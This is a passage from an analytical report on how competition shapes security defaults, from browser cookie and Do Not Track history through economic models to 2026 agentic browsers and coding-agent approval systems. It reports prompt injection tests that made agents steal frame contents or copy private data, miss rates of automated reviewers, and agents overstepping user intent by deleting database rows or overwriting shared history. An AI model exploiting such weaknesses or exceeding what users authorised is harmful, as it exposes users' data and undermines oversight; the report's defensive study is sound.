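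Lost advertising revenue was a large part of the problem. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) worked with Google and advertising companies on trials in the first half of 2024. The CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) found that websites earned around 30% less each time they showed an advert without third-party cookies, even with Google's replacements. Only some of the industry participated, and Google improved the tools afterwards, so the eventual loss might have been smaller. Google would have shared the loss because it places adverts on other companies' websites. Apple and Mozilla had no comparable business to protect, since Apple earns most of its money from devices and Mozilla from search engines that pay to be Firefox's default.

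But Google also stood to gain from removing the cookies. Its competitors in advertising relied on them, while Google could still learn about people from its own services. The CMA (2025) had worried that Google would stop its competitors from tracking people while continuing to do so itself. In February 2022 it accepted binding commitments from Google to consult the industry, involve regulators in the design and not favour its own advertising business. These did not require Google to keep third-party cookies, but Fortune attributes the delay until 2024 to the regulator's concerns. Chrome's dominance meant that changing a browser setting could affect competition in advertising, and the regulator's efforts to protect that competition delayed the safer default.

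Google does not appear to have lost users by continuing to allow third-party cookies by default. In October 2026 Chrome still accounted for about two thirds of web use on personal computers, more than six years after Safari and Firefox had changed their defaults. Most people cannot see tracking happen, and those who mind can block third-party cookies in Chrome's settings or use its Incognito mode, which blocks them by default. Since few people change their settings, these options protect far fewer users than a default would. Pressure from Safari and Firefox probably contributed to Google's 2020 promise, but it was not strong enough to make Google keep it.

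### Do Not Track and the need for cooperation

Microsoft tried to compete on tracking protection several years before Apple's new restrictions. In May 2012 it announced that Internet Explorer 10 would be the first browser to send the Do Not Track signal by default. The signal is sent with each page request and asks the website not to track the user. Dean Hachamovitch, who still led the browser team, predicted that consumers would "favor products designed with their privacy in mind", according to eWeek's *Microsoft Sets Do Not Track as Default in Internet Explorer 10*. Microsoft also had a survey in which 75% of PC users in the United States and Europe wanted the signal on, and its chief privacy officer, Brendon Lynch, promised to "compete on privacy" (Out-Law News (2012)).

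The signal did nothing unless websites honoured it, and many of them earned money from tracking. The IAB, an advertising trade body, warned on the day of the announcement that the default would harm businesses, particularly publishers (*“Do Not Track” Set to “On” By Default in Internet Explorer 10*, 2012). In October an alliance of advertising groups told its members that they could ignore the signal. Roy Fielding, who was helping to write the W3C's standard for it, wrote a patch that made the Apache web server ignore the signal from Internet Explorer 10. About 60% of websites ran on Apache, according to The Register's *Apache man disables Internet Explorer 10 privacy setting* (2012).

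Fielding objected that the signal was supposed to express a user's own decision. If every copy of Internet Explorer sent it, a website could not tell who had asked for privacy. Three months before the patch, Lynch had defended the default in *To Track or Not to Track*, arguing that any setting needs a starting position and that this one should not favour tracking. Lynch was right that leaving the signal off is also a vendor's choice. But honouring the signal was voluntary and meant giving up revenue, and Microsoft's default gave websites an easy excuse to refuse.

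In April 2015, Microsoft stopped turning on the Do Not Track signal by default, saying that websites could otherwise argue that it did not reflect the user's preference (Microsoft, 2015). Websites could no longer use that argument against new versions of Microsoft's browsers, but most still did not adopt the standard. Fielding and Singer (2019) reported in *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* that the W3C group was ending its work because too few companies had deployed the standard and there was no sign of planned support. The default therefore cannot have been the main reason that Do Not Track failed. Websites had little to gain from honouring the signal, whether the user or the browser maker had turned it on.

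Safari's cookie blocking cut into the same advertising revenue, but it worked because Apple could stop the browser from sending the cookies without anyone else's agreement. Agent vendors have a similar choice. They can use a sandbox, which limits what an agent can do even if a web page is hostile, or a default that relies on websites to respect a signal, which protects users only if those websites cooperate.

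## Do more competitors mean better security?

Some browser protections spread quickly and others slowly, but roughly the same companies were competing in both cases, so this history doesn't show whether one more competitor would have made browsers safer. Economists have studied the question using mathematical models and records of how quickly vendors fix security flaws.

The results suggest that a vendor with no rivals has little reason to spend on security, but adding competitors to a crowded market can reduce what each vendor spends. Whether customers can compare vendors probably matters more than how many vendors there are.

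### Free browsers that compete only on security

*The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017) models vendors that give away a browser and earn money from each user, mainly through search advertising. Because the browser is already free, vendors cannot attract users by cutting its price, and in the model they can do so only by making it more secure.

All the vendors choose their level of security, s, at the same time. Their choice depends on four quantities:

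- n is the number of firms in the market.
- B is the installed base, the share of all users who stay with their current browser whatever rivals offer.
- a is the revenue that a vendor earns from each user.
- φ sets the cost of security. Reaching level s costs φs²/2, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

Users outside the installed base divide among the vendors in proportion to security. If one browser is twice as secure as its only rival, it gets two thirds of them. With S as the sum of all the vendors' security levels and b as a vendor's own loyal users, the vendor's profit is

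a × [b + (1 − B) × s/S] − φs²/2

A small improvement in security brings in extra revenue at the rate a(1 − B)(S − s)/S² and adds cost at the rate φs. The vendor keeps improving its browser until the two rates are equal. Since all vendors face the same costs and earn the same amount per user, they all settle on the same level of security, which makes S equal to ns. The balance between extra revenue and extra cost then becomes

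a(1 − B)(n − 1)/(n²s) = φs

and solving for s gives

s = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ]

The table shows the results when a/φ is 1. The last column adds up what all the firms spend.

| Number of firms | Security level with no loyal users | Security level if half of users are loyal | Total security spending as a share of revenue, with no loyal users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 25% |
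| 5 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 40% |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 44% |

A monopolist spends nothing on security because everyone already uses its browser and better security cannot bring in new users. Security rises from zero to its highest level when one rival enters, then falls with each additional rival.

Security falls as the number of firms grows because a firm with a smaller market share gains less from an improvement. Suppose all the firms start at the same level of security and one improves by 10%. It gains 2.4% of the market if there are two firms but only 1.1% if there are eight, and the improvement costs the same in both cases. Eight firms spend more in total than two, but each pays to protect only its own browser, so every user gets a less secure product.

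The model's prediction that a monopolist will spend nothing on security is too pessimistic for a company that sells other products, because the model leaves out how security in one product affects trust in another. Microsoft committed itself to security in 2002, when Internet Explorer had no serious rival, partly to win trust for its new software platform.

Its most important assumption is that users can see how secure each browser is and choose on that alone. Real users also cared about tabs and speed, and few could have compared two browsers' sandboxes. Jo allows for some of this by counting users as loyal if they lack information about security or find it hard to switch. If 90% of users were loyal, two firms would each choose a security level of only 0.16, less than half the level eight firms would choose if everyone compared browsers and switched freely. The number of agent vendors may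 therefore matter less than whether buyers can judge an agent's security and how easily they can leave.

Jo also concludes that a dominant vendor with many loyal users will invest less as its share grows. This follows from the formula, but the vendor's smaller rivals will invest less too. A vendor keeps its loyal users whatever it does, so its decision depends on how many users in the whole market are open to switching. If a dominant vendor locks in half the market, a new entrant with a safer product can win only the other half.

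*A Model of Information Security and Competition* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2026) starts from the observation that hackers prefer to attack companies with many customers, which makes a popular product riskier to use. In the model, firms whose products are funded by advertising use security to take customers from each other and may even spend too much on it. Firms that compete on price always spend too little, because better security makes price competition more intense. The advertising result may therefore not carry over to agents that charge a subscription, since their vendors can also compete on price.

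This is probably because the risk of attack discourages some customers from joining the largest vendor, so a price cut attracts fewer of them. Better security removes that worry and makes price cuts more effective. All the vendors may then end up charging less, which gives them a reason to invest less in security. The browsers Jo studied are closer to the advertising case, whereas many agents charge their users.

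### What 586 browser flaws showed

Jo tested the model on 586 browser flaws that researchers found and vendors patched between January 2007 and December 2016. The data came from three programmes that report flaws privately to vendors: the Zero Day Initiative and iDefense, which pay outside researchers for their discoveries, and Google's Project Zero. Vendors released patches an average of 100 days after a programme reported the flaw to them, and the longest wait was 302 days.

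The number of competitors, counting every browser with more than 0.5% of the market, varied between four and eight over the decade. Patches came about 5 days sooner when there was one fewer competitor, after controlling for the vendor, the date, the age of the software, the timing of disclosure, and the type and severity of the flaw. The uncertainty range for this estimate is from less than one day to about ten. Jo found the same pattern with a measure of concentration that also accounts for each firm's size.

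Five days is a small difference when the average wait is 100 days. Differences between vendors were larger. Other things being equal, Mozilla and Google each released patches more than 20 days sooner than Microsoft.

The sample also overrepresents Internet Explorer, which accounted for 441 of the flaws, about three quarters, but less than a third of the browser flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database over the same period. Chrome had slightly more flaws than Internet Explorer in that database but only 32 in the sample. The result therefore mostly describes how quickly Microsoft released patches as the browser market changed.

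Other changes in the industry could have produced the same pattern. At any given time, every vendor faced the same number of competitors, so the comparison is between different periods. Jo allowed for a steady trend over the decade, but that would not remove the effect of a sudden change, such as a wave of attacks that made every vendor hurry.

The data also include only flaws that vendors patched. A vendor that ignored its hardest flaws would look faster than one that took a year to fix them. Flaws from late 2016 appear only if the vendor fixed them quickly, because the data end that December.

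Patching speed, even if measured perfectly, covers only part of security. It shows how quickly a vendor fixes known flaws, whereas safer defaults limit the damage from flaws that nobody has reported yet. Microsoft could have patched every ActiveX flaw within a day and still let web pages prompt users repeatedly until they installed malicious controls.

### Do dominant vendors patch more slowly?

Jo also reports that vendors with a very large market share release patches more slowly. In fact, the estimates imply that this depends on how many rivals the vendor has. In the version of the analysis with statistically significant results, having more than 40% of the market multiplies a vendor's expected patching time by

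5.939 × 1.298^(−n)

where n is again the number of firms. Jo does not give this formula, but it follows from combining two of the published estimates. With four firms in the market, the multiplier is about 2.1, so the dominant vendor takes twice as long as it would with a smaller share. With six firms the multiplier is 1.2, and with seven it is 0.96, which is practically no difference. The average number of firms in the data was 6.8, so dominance made little difference under typical conditions.

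The same estimates suggest that more competitors slow patching by smaller vendors but speed it up by the dominant one, which usually has the most users to protect. With one fewer competitor, patching time falls by about 7% for a vendor with less than 40% of the market and rises by about 21% for a vendor above that share.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the main result because only about 13% of the flaws affected a browser with more than 40% of the market. The dominance estimates were also not statistically significant when Jo used ordinary linear regression instead.

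The published version of the study, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), uses data from 2009 to 2018, so its exact estimates may differ. It again finds that vendors can respond faster in a more concentrated market, but this effect weakens when a vendor becomes too dominant.

### When rivals share the same flaw

Disclosure made a much larger difference in the 2017 data than the number of competitors did. The three programmes practised coordinated disclosure, reporting each flaw privately and publishing it after an agreed period of three to six months, depending on the programme. Jo found that patches came about 49 days sooner when a programme published on time than when it published late.

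The programmes also publish a flaw once a patch exists, so a quick patch leads to timely publication. This may account for some of the 49 days, and possibly most of them, rather than the deadline making vendors hurry.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, provide better evidence that disclosure speeds up patching. They estimated that disclosure raised a vendor's likelihood of releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Because the estimate concerns flaws that are still unpatched, it is less likely to reflect cases where an early patch led to publication. Vendors also responded more slowly to flaws that had not been disclosed by CERT, the coordination centre whose advice featured in the Download.Ject attack.

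A competitor can also reveal a flaw by fixing it. Suppose two rival email programs use the same flawed code to open images. When one vendor releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. They can then attack the other vendor's customers, who may also notice that the rival fixed the problem first.

*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) studied flaws shared by several vendors. It found that vendors patched faster when a direct rival had the same flaw. They also patched faster when the flaw affected companies in other markets, which could expose the flaw by patching it but could not easily take the vendors' customers.

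*Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), an earlier version of the study, estimated that the threat of disclosure brought a patch forward by about 24 days and competition for customers by 52 days on average. Companies that share code may also help each other fix it, which would speed up patches without competitive pressure, but that would not easily explain why rivals had a separate and larger effect, since direct rivals are usually the least willing to help each other.

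This seems to contradict Jo's finding that fewer competitors meant faster patches, but the two studies measured different things. Jo counted all the browsers on the market, whether or not they had the flaw. Customers can compare how quickly Microsoft and Mozilla fix a flaw only if both companies' browsers have it. When two products share a flaw, the slower vendor's customers are also in more danger once the other vendor has released its patch.

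Jo's data also included no market with fewer than four browsers. A few direct rivals may therefore make a vendor patch faster, while a seventh or eighth competitor may reduce the reward for doing so. Jo's model predicts this pattern, with security rising when a monopolist gets its first rival and then declining as more enter.

The studies agree that having more customers can give a vendor an incentive to patch quickly. Arora and colleagues found that a 10% increase in a product's sales was associated with a patch arriving about 2.5 days sooner. Writing a patch costs about the same for a thousand customers as for a million, so a larger vendor gets more benefit for its money. Small vendors in a crowded market have to spread the same cost over fewer customers.

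A rival's patch probably puts more pressure on a vendor now than it did at the time of these studies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws* quotes an expert who had heard from vendors that attackers could start exploiting a flaw six hours and 40 minutes after a patch is released. A vendor that fixes the same flaw 24 days after its rival now leaves its customers exposed for almost all of that time.

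Agent vendors often face similar attacks, because agents from different companies read the same emails and web pages. If researchers test one prompt injection attack on several agents and publish the results, buyers can compare the vendors directly. The research on shared flaws suggests that such comparisons would put more pressure on vendors than a new agent whose security nobody has tested.

### Agents built on another company's model

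Many agent vendors buy access to a language model from another company, and either company can make the agent safer. In Tsoy's model of this situation, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider and the agencies can both pay for extra safety training to make such accidents less likely.

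The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm next decides how much training to add and then how much to sell. More training always reduces accidents, but with diminishing returns.

The firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit because they compete for each other's customers. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more, but the industry gains nothing when customers move between firms.

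Tsoy gives only general formulas, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that doubling safety training halves the accidents that training can prevent, and that the firms' products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical). Two competing firms would then each choose about 15% more safety training than would maximise their joint profit, and five firms would each choose about 53% more.

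However, each firm's safety level falls as more firms compete. With the same numbers, it is about 17% lower with five firms than with two, and 28% lower with eight. The firms divide the market and earn less on each sale, so each has less to gain from cutting its accident costs. The level that would maximise joint profit falls even faster, so the gap between it and the level each firm chooses grows. Jo's formula, which describes free browsers rather than firms that sell a product, gives similar declines of 20% and 34%.

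The provider, by contrast, does more safety training as the number of firms grows, because its training makes every firm's product safer and it can charge more firms for the same work. With enough firms, it may do so much that the firms add nothing themselves. In Tsoy's model, more firms make products less safe when the market is small, but safer once the provider's contribution is large enough to replace the firms' own.

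Even so, the provider may invest too little, because it has to negotiate its fees. Suppose it captures half of the benefit through a subscription fee, and that quadrupling its general training only doubles the value of that training to the firms. As long as the firms still add their own training, the provider would do only a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's profit. The firms would make up the shortfall, so their products would be just as safe but would cost more to make safe. Customers get a less safe product only if the provider's training would have gone beyond what the firms would do themselves.

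Competition between model providers might not solve this problem. Tsoy briefly considers a market with several providers where switching is costly for firms. The firms can then negotiate lower fees, but nobody changes how much they invest in safety. This extension of the model is only a sketch, and it leaves out the possibility that a provider could win customers by offering a safer language model.

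Some agent vendors, including Anthropic and OpenAI, make their own language models. They don't have to negotiate a fee with another company for those models, so this reason for investing too little does not apply to their own agents. It could still apply to the models they sell to other vendors.

The model's optimistic result depends on the firms bearing the cost of accidents, through lost reputation or penalties. If they bore only half of it, their safety level in the earlier example would fall by about 29%, and if they bore none, they would have no reason to add safety training. Tsoy shows that making the provider share the existing costs would not change anyone's investment, because the provider would raise its fees to cover its share.

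### Risks that one company cannot contain

Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller accidents, such as offensive replies or bad advice. Competition may have a very different effect if one company's mistake can harm all the others.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between AI labs that share this kind of risk. A lab that develops advanced AI sooner has a better chance of winning the market, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. In the main scenario, three labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common limit on research set to maximise their combined payoff.

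Each lab goes too fast because it counts only its own share of the losses its speed might cause. That share is a third with three labs and a sixth with six. Adding labs therefore makes each one go faster, if the industry's total risk at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own risk instead, each lab may slow down as others enter, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

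The 18- and 69-month figures depend on an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which Gan treats as the upper end of a range, so they are not forecasts. The model also keeps safety effort fixed, so it describes how fast labs develop AI, not which defaults they choose for their agents.

Gan and Tsoy reach different conclusions about competition largely because they make different assumptions about who bears the losses from a mistake. In Tsoy's model, a travel agency bears the losses from its own chatbot's accidents, so preventing them gives it an advantage over its rivals. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down to prevent a catastrophe protects its rivals as much as itself and makes it easier for them to overtake it.

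## How do the default settings of today's agents differ?

Agent vendors make several separate security choices, including what an agent may do without asking, which files and websites it can reach, and whether a person or another model reviews risky actions. In the economic models, security is instead a single quantity that each vendor raises or lowers.

Vendors of agentic browsers, which have a built-in agent that can read web pages and sometimes act on them, have chosen very different default settings. The agents that can do the most for a user are also the most exposed to hostile websites. Coding agents have become more alike during 2026 because Anthropic and OpenAI have both built automated reviewers that can handle most approval prompts in the user's place.

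### What vendors documented at the end of 2025

The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, is the broadest survey, recording 45 facts about each of 30 agents chosen from 95 candidates. Twelve were chat assistants with tools, five were browser or computer agents, and 13 were platforms for automating business tasks. The Index uses public information up to 31 December 2025. Vendors were invited to correct it, but only four sent substantive comments. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so where the Index records no safeguard, the vendor may have one but not have described it.

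The Index rates autonomy from level 1, where the user directs every step, to level 5, where the user only watches. Chat assistants mostly worked at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business agents needed a lot of human input during design, but once running they often reached levels 3 to 5, and an incoming email could trigger one with nobody present.

Three developer tools asked for approval before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, whereas four browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Perplexity's browser, Comet, gave users little chance to intervene between the request and the result. Four of the 30 agents had no documented way for users to stop them.

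Eight agents limited what their tools could do, seven had defences against prompt injection, and nine had no documented guardrails. Vendors of business platforms often left protection to the customer. Seven of the 13 described guardrails that customers could set up but described no sandbox. HubSpot's platform required approval by default, but agents that started automatically could run without it.

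### What each product does by default

Defaults have changed since then, so the table below dates each entry. Most of the browser entries come from *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026). In January and February 2026, the two University of Washington researchers recorded what each agent did at the user's request and where it asked for further permission. Details of Chrome's safeguards come from *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). The coding agent entries come from Anthropic's *Permission modes* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

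| Product | Date | What it does without further approval | Limits on its reach | Less restricted option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | Jan–Feb 2026 | Reads the open page | Does not read embedded frames; asks before switching to Agent Mode | Agent Mode, which reads frames and fills in forms |
| Comet | Jan–Feb 2026 | Reads pages and frames; fills in text | Does not enter passwords or read tabs from other sites | None in the tests; already acts on pages |
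| Gemini in Chrome | Dec 2025–Feb 2026 | Reads pages and frames | Asks before opening listed banking and medical sites or signing in | Auto Browse, which fills in forms |
| Claude in Chrome | Jan–Feb 2026 | Reads pages and frames; fills in text; runs code on pages | Blocks some sensitive sites, such as banks | A setting marked "high risk" that allows most actions |
| Edge with Copilot | Jan–Feb 2026 | Reads the page and other open tabs | Does not read frames, click or type | None in the tests |
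| Brave Leo | Jan–Feb 2026 | Reads the page | Does not read frames, click or type; asks before reading other tabs | None in the tests |
| Firefox AI Mode | Jan–Feb 2026 | Reads the page's main text when the user clicks a button | Does not read frames or other tabs, click or type | None in the tests |
| Claude Code | Nov 2026 | Takes most actions once an automated check has passed them | Sandbox is a separate setting | Bypass mode, which skips nearly all checks |
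| Codex | May 2026 | Reads, edits and runs commands in the project folder | Sandbox on, network off | Automated review of requests to leave the sandbox; full access with no sandbox or approvals |

By default, Claude Code relies on judging each action, while OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies on limiting what any action can reach. Suppose a coding agent tries to upload a project file to an unfamiliar website. For Claude Code to stop the upload, a second model has to flag it as something the user did not ask for. Codex's sandbox has no network access, so the upload fails unless the user approves it. Codex also recommends read-only access for folders without version control, presumably because the user could not easily undo a bad edit.

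Claude Code keeps a stricter default for some sessions. It starts in Manual mode, which asks the user before most edits and commands, when an organisation uses its settings for HIPAA (the US health privacy law) or when another program starts the session. In sessions started by another program, Claude Code blocks any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for that approval.

The coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot also let users work faster with fewer approvals. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, both let a user approve a whole session in advance or turn on a mode that skips approvals entirely. Copilot can also approve commands automatically when they run in a sandbox.

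Users host the OpenClaw agent themselves, so they have to choose the computer it runs on and the accounts it can use. OpenAI runs persistent agents of this kind with Codex's sandbox, automated review, a distinct identity for the agent, and monitoring. Few home users are likely to build all of these safeguards.

### How agents weaken the same-origin policy

Conventional browsers enforce the same-origin policy, a rule that stops one website from reading or controlling another site's content. If a user has a bank account open in one tab and a hostile website in another, the hostile site cannot read or control the bank's page. The rule also applies within a page, so an advert in a frame from another company's site cannot read the page around it.

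An agent can undo this separation even if the browser has no flaw, because it reads on behalf of a user who is allowed to see both the bank account and the hostile website. If the agent has both in view and can type, an instruction hidden on the hostile page might cause it to copy information from one to the other. The protection of the same-origin policy then depends on how well the model resists prompt injection.

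The Washington researchers built harmless test websites and tried seven agentic browsers on them. Four of the browsers read frames from other sites: Atlas in Agent Mode, Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome and Comet. On Atlas, the researchers demonstrated that a page could steal the contents of a frame and that a frame could steal the contents of the page around it.

The other three met the preconditions for the same theft, but their models refused Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple attempts at prompt injection. The researchers were not trying to develop sophisticated attacks, so these refusals do not show that a determined attacker would fail. Claude in Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could also read passwords that the page displayed as dots, and Claude in Chrome could run its own code inside a page. Summarizing a page or filling out a web form rarely requires such access.

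Brave, Edge and Firefox were safer mainly because their agents did less. None of them read frames, even from the same site, and none could type. Firefox had the clearest limit, because clicking its summary button sent the model a visible prompt containing only the page's main text. Edge, however, was the only browser whose agent freely read several tabs from different websites.

An agent's memory can create risks even without prompt injection. Late in the tests, the researchers asked Comet which animals a fictional user called Alice liked, and it correctly combined answers from several pages they had visited earlier. Atlas and Gemini also drew on past chats. If one of the pages Comet drew on had been a fake bank site, it might later have given the user the fake site's phone number as the bank's.

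The researchers reported their findings to every vendor more than 60 days before publishing. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack, and Anthropic, Mozilla and Perplexity had not replied by publication. The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. The study's website, updated in April 2026, only advises caution, particularly with Claude in Chrome.

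A buyer trying out these browsers would quickly notice that Firefox cannot fill in a form, but would have to build special test pages to notice that Comet reads across sites. Vendors therefore have a stronger commercial reason to add abilities than to add isolation. Gemini could not fill in forms in the study's earlier tests, but Google added that ability in late January, while the study was under way.

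### Chrome's origin sets and second model

Google has tried to let its agent act across websites without giving it access to all of them. Parker, of Chrome's security team, describes a gating function that decides which sites are relevant to the user's task. The design has two lists of sites, called origin sets. The agent can read sites on the read-only list, and it can read, click and type on those on the read-writable list. It receives nothing from any other site, even one embedded in a frame on a page it is reading.

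If a user asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could be read-only and the supermarket's site read-writable. The agent would not see an advert from an unrelated company on the recipe page. If a hostile comment on that page fooled the agent, it still could not open the user's email, because the email site would be on neither the read-only nor the read-writable list. The gating function does not read web pages, so the comment could not make it add the email site.

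A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks each action the agent proposes and vetoes those that do not serve the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the page, which makes it hard for an attacker to influence. After repeated vetoes, the agent can hand the task back to the user.

Chrome also asks for confirmation before the agent opens a banking or medical site, which it identifies from a fixed list, and it always asks before the agent uses a saved password. But Google promises only that the agent will try to pause before making a purchase or sending a message, because a model has to recognise that the step is sensitive.

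As of December 2025, Google had released only a simpler version of this design, which tracked the read-writable list but not the read-only one. That may be why the Washington researchers found Gemini reading frames from other sites a few weeks later. Google said it would adjust the system to reduce unnecessary friction and improve security, and it offered up to $20,000 to anyone who demonstrated a breach of its boundaries.

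Even the full design depends on correctly identifying where content came from, which browsers often fail to do. Many websites load scripts from other companies that write text directly into the main page, and the browser treats that text as the site's own. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) examined 1,270 real web pages and found that browsers misattributed 58.7% of third-party elements in this way. Chrome's agent would see such an element even if Chrome would have hidden the same content from it in a frame. The critic or a confirmation could still stop the agent's next action.

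Site boundaries are also a poor guide to what is harmful. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) proposes applying the browser rule that separates sites to agents, and *SPIDES* (2026) tested a strict version. The rule required approval in all 25 runs of a harmless task that moved information between two sites. But it never required approval when a hostile message instructed the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into a public profile on the same social network, and the attack succeeded all 25 times.

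The inbox owner from the beginning has the same problem. The attacker's email and last year's tax return are in one mailbox, so a rule about websites cannot separate them. The agent's vendor has to limit what the agent can send, or have someone or something check each message.

Iqbal's own prototype limits the agent more tightly by showing the model one page element at a time and allowing only the actions that element normally supports. On 1,091 real pages, 12.8% of attacks got past its planning stage, compared with 73.1% for a conventional agent, and the prototype disrupted 3.7% of tasks. Each attack that got through could only produce a request for the user's consent, so the user's safety would then depend on whether they read it.

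### Why vendors are removing prompts

Anthropic initially reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. The high rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, so they seem more willing to disagree about a whole task than about one command among hundreds.

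Many users have also set their agents to skip some permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

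OpenAI saw the same habits among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run any program it writes in Python. They attribute such rules to frequent approval prompts.

Many people who review an agent's code carefully pay less attention to its actions. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Reviewing the finished code would not show that the agent had read a private file or contacted an outside server while writing it.

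According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, users may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, tiredness or deadline pressure rather than trust in the agent. A vendor that looked only at usage data could mistake these approvals for a sign that its customers don't want safeguards. Some approval prompts are also impossible to answer well. In 31 of the 290 reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files. Some users who want fewer prompts might therefore be satisfied with clearer ones.

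Both companies replaced the human reviewer instead. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. When the agent requests an action outside the sandbox, a second agent considers the user's intent and the likely harm, then approves or refuses it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. Of the other 720, Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those seven cases, which left the user with three requests to handle instead of 720.

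Auto-review was still optional in OpenAI's May documentation, and by default the user answered approval requests. In August OpenAI made Auto-review easier to turn on but tightened other settings. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) describes a new option that hands approvals to Auto-review, along with a block on using credentials in projects the user has not marked as trusted. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removed a popular shortcut for running without prompts and made the sandbox block access when it could not apply a restriction properly.

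Anthropic went further by making auto mode, which it had launched as an optional preview, the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August. By November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as the HIPAA settings. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps for individual and team customers. Anthropic stopped charging those customers for the extra computing the check requires, so they no longer save money by turning it off.

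Neither company made its least restricted mode the default, although a quarter of Claude Code sessions had been starting in such a mode. Competing on convenience has so far led both companies to automate the check rather than drop it.

### Are fewer prompts as safe?

Automated review is probably safer than what most users do. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, it caught many more of the dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. Another limitation is that a model graded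 the harm.

Automated review may be less safe than a careful human reviewer. Before launch, Anthropic tested the check on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In the cases it missed, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, a request to tidy up some code does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

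Anthropic accepted some of those misses to make the product more convenient. The check has a quick, deliberately overcautious first stage and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first one blocks. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the 52 cases but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% and raised misses to 17%. Users would notice if the agent stopped for one action in twelve, but most would never learn about a miss.

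At the time, Anthropic said that auto mode was a big improvement for people who skipped all checks but "arguably a regression" for people who approved every action carefully. The new default applied to both groups. Users who had chosen a mode in their settings could keep it, but careful users who had relied on the old default got auto mode unless they switched back. By then, auto mode's check had improved. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had attacked it with synthetic cases, and after Anthropic strengthened it, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

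OpenAI's results are similar. Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and 99.3% of prompt injection attempts to run hostile code or steal data. Trębacz and colleagues say testers still managed to mislead Auto-review and that it should not count as a guarantee. The companies that sell these checks produced most of the figures. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) independently compares approval systems, but it ran Claude Code's check on an OpenAI model, so it does not measure the version customers normally get.

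Automated review also helps more with some models than with others. In the prompt injection tests that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, attacks on Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Attacks on Anthropic's newest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without a check, so there were few left for auto mode to stop. A vendor that trains a more resistant model can therefore remove approval prompts at less risk than one that adds a reviewer to a weaker model.

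Sandboxes also reduce approval prompts, because an action that cannot reach anything important does not need approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's finding that automatically approving sandboxed actions cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. A sandbox's protection does not depend on a model's judgement, but it cannot cover what the agent needs for its task. A coding agent can still damage the files it is editing, and Auto-review does not check those edits because they happen inside the sandbox.

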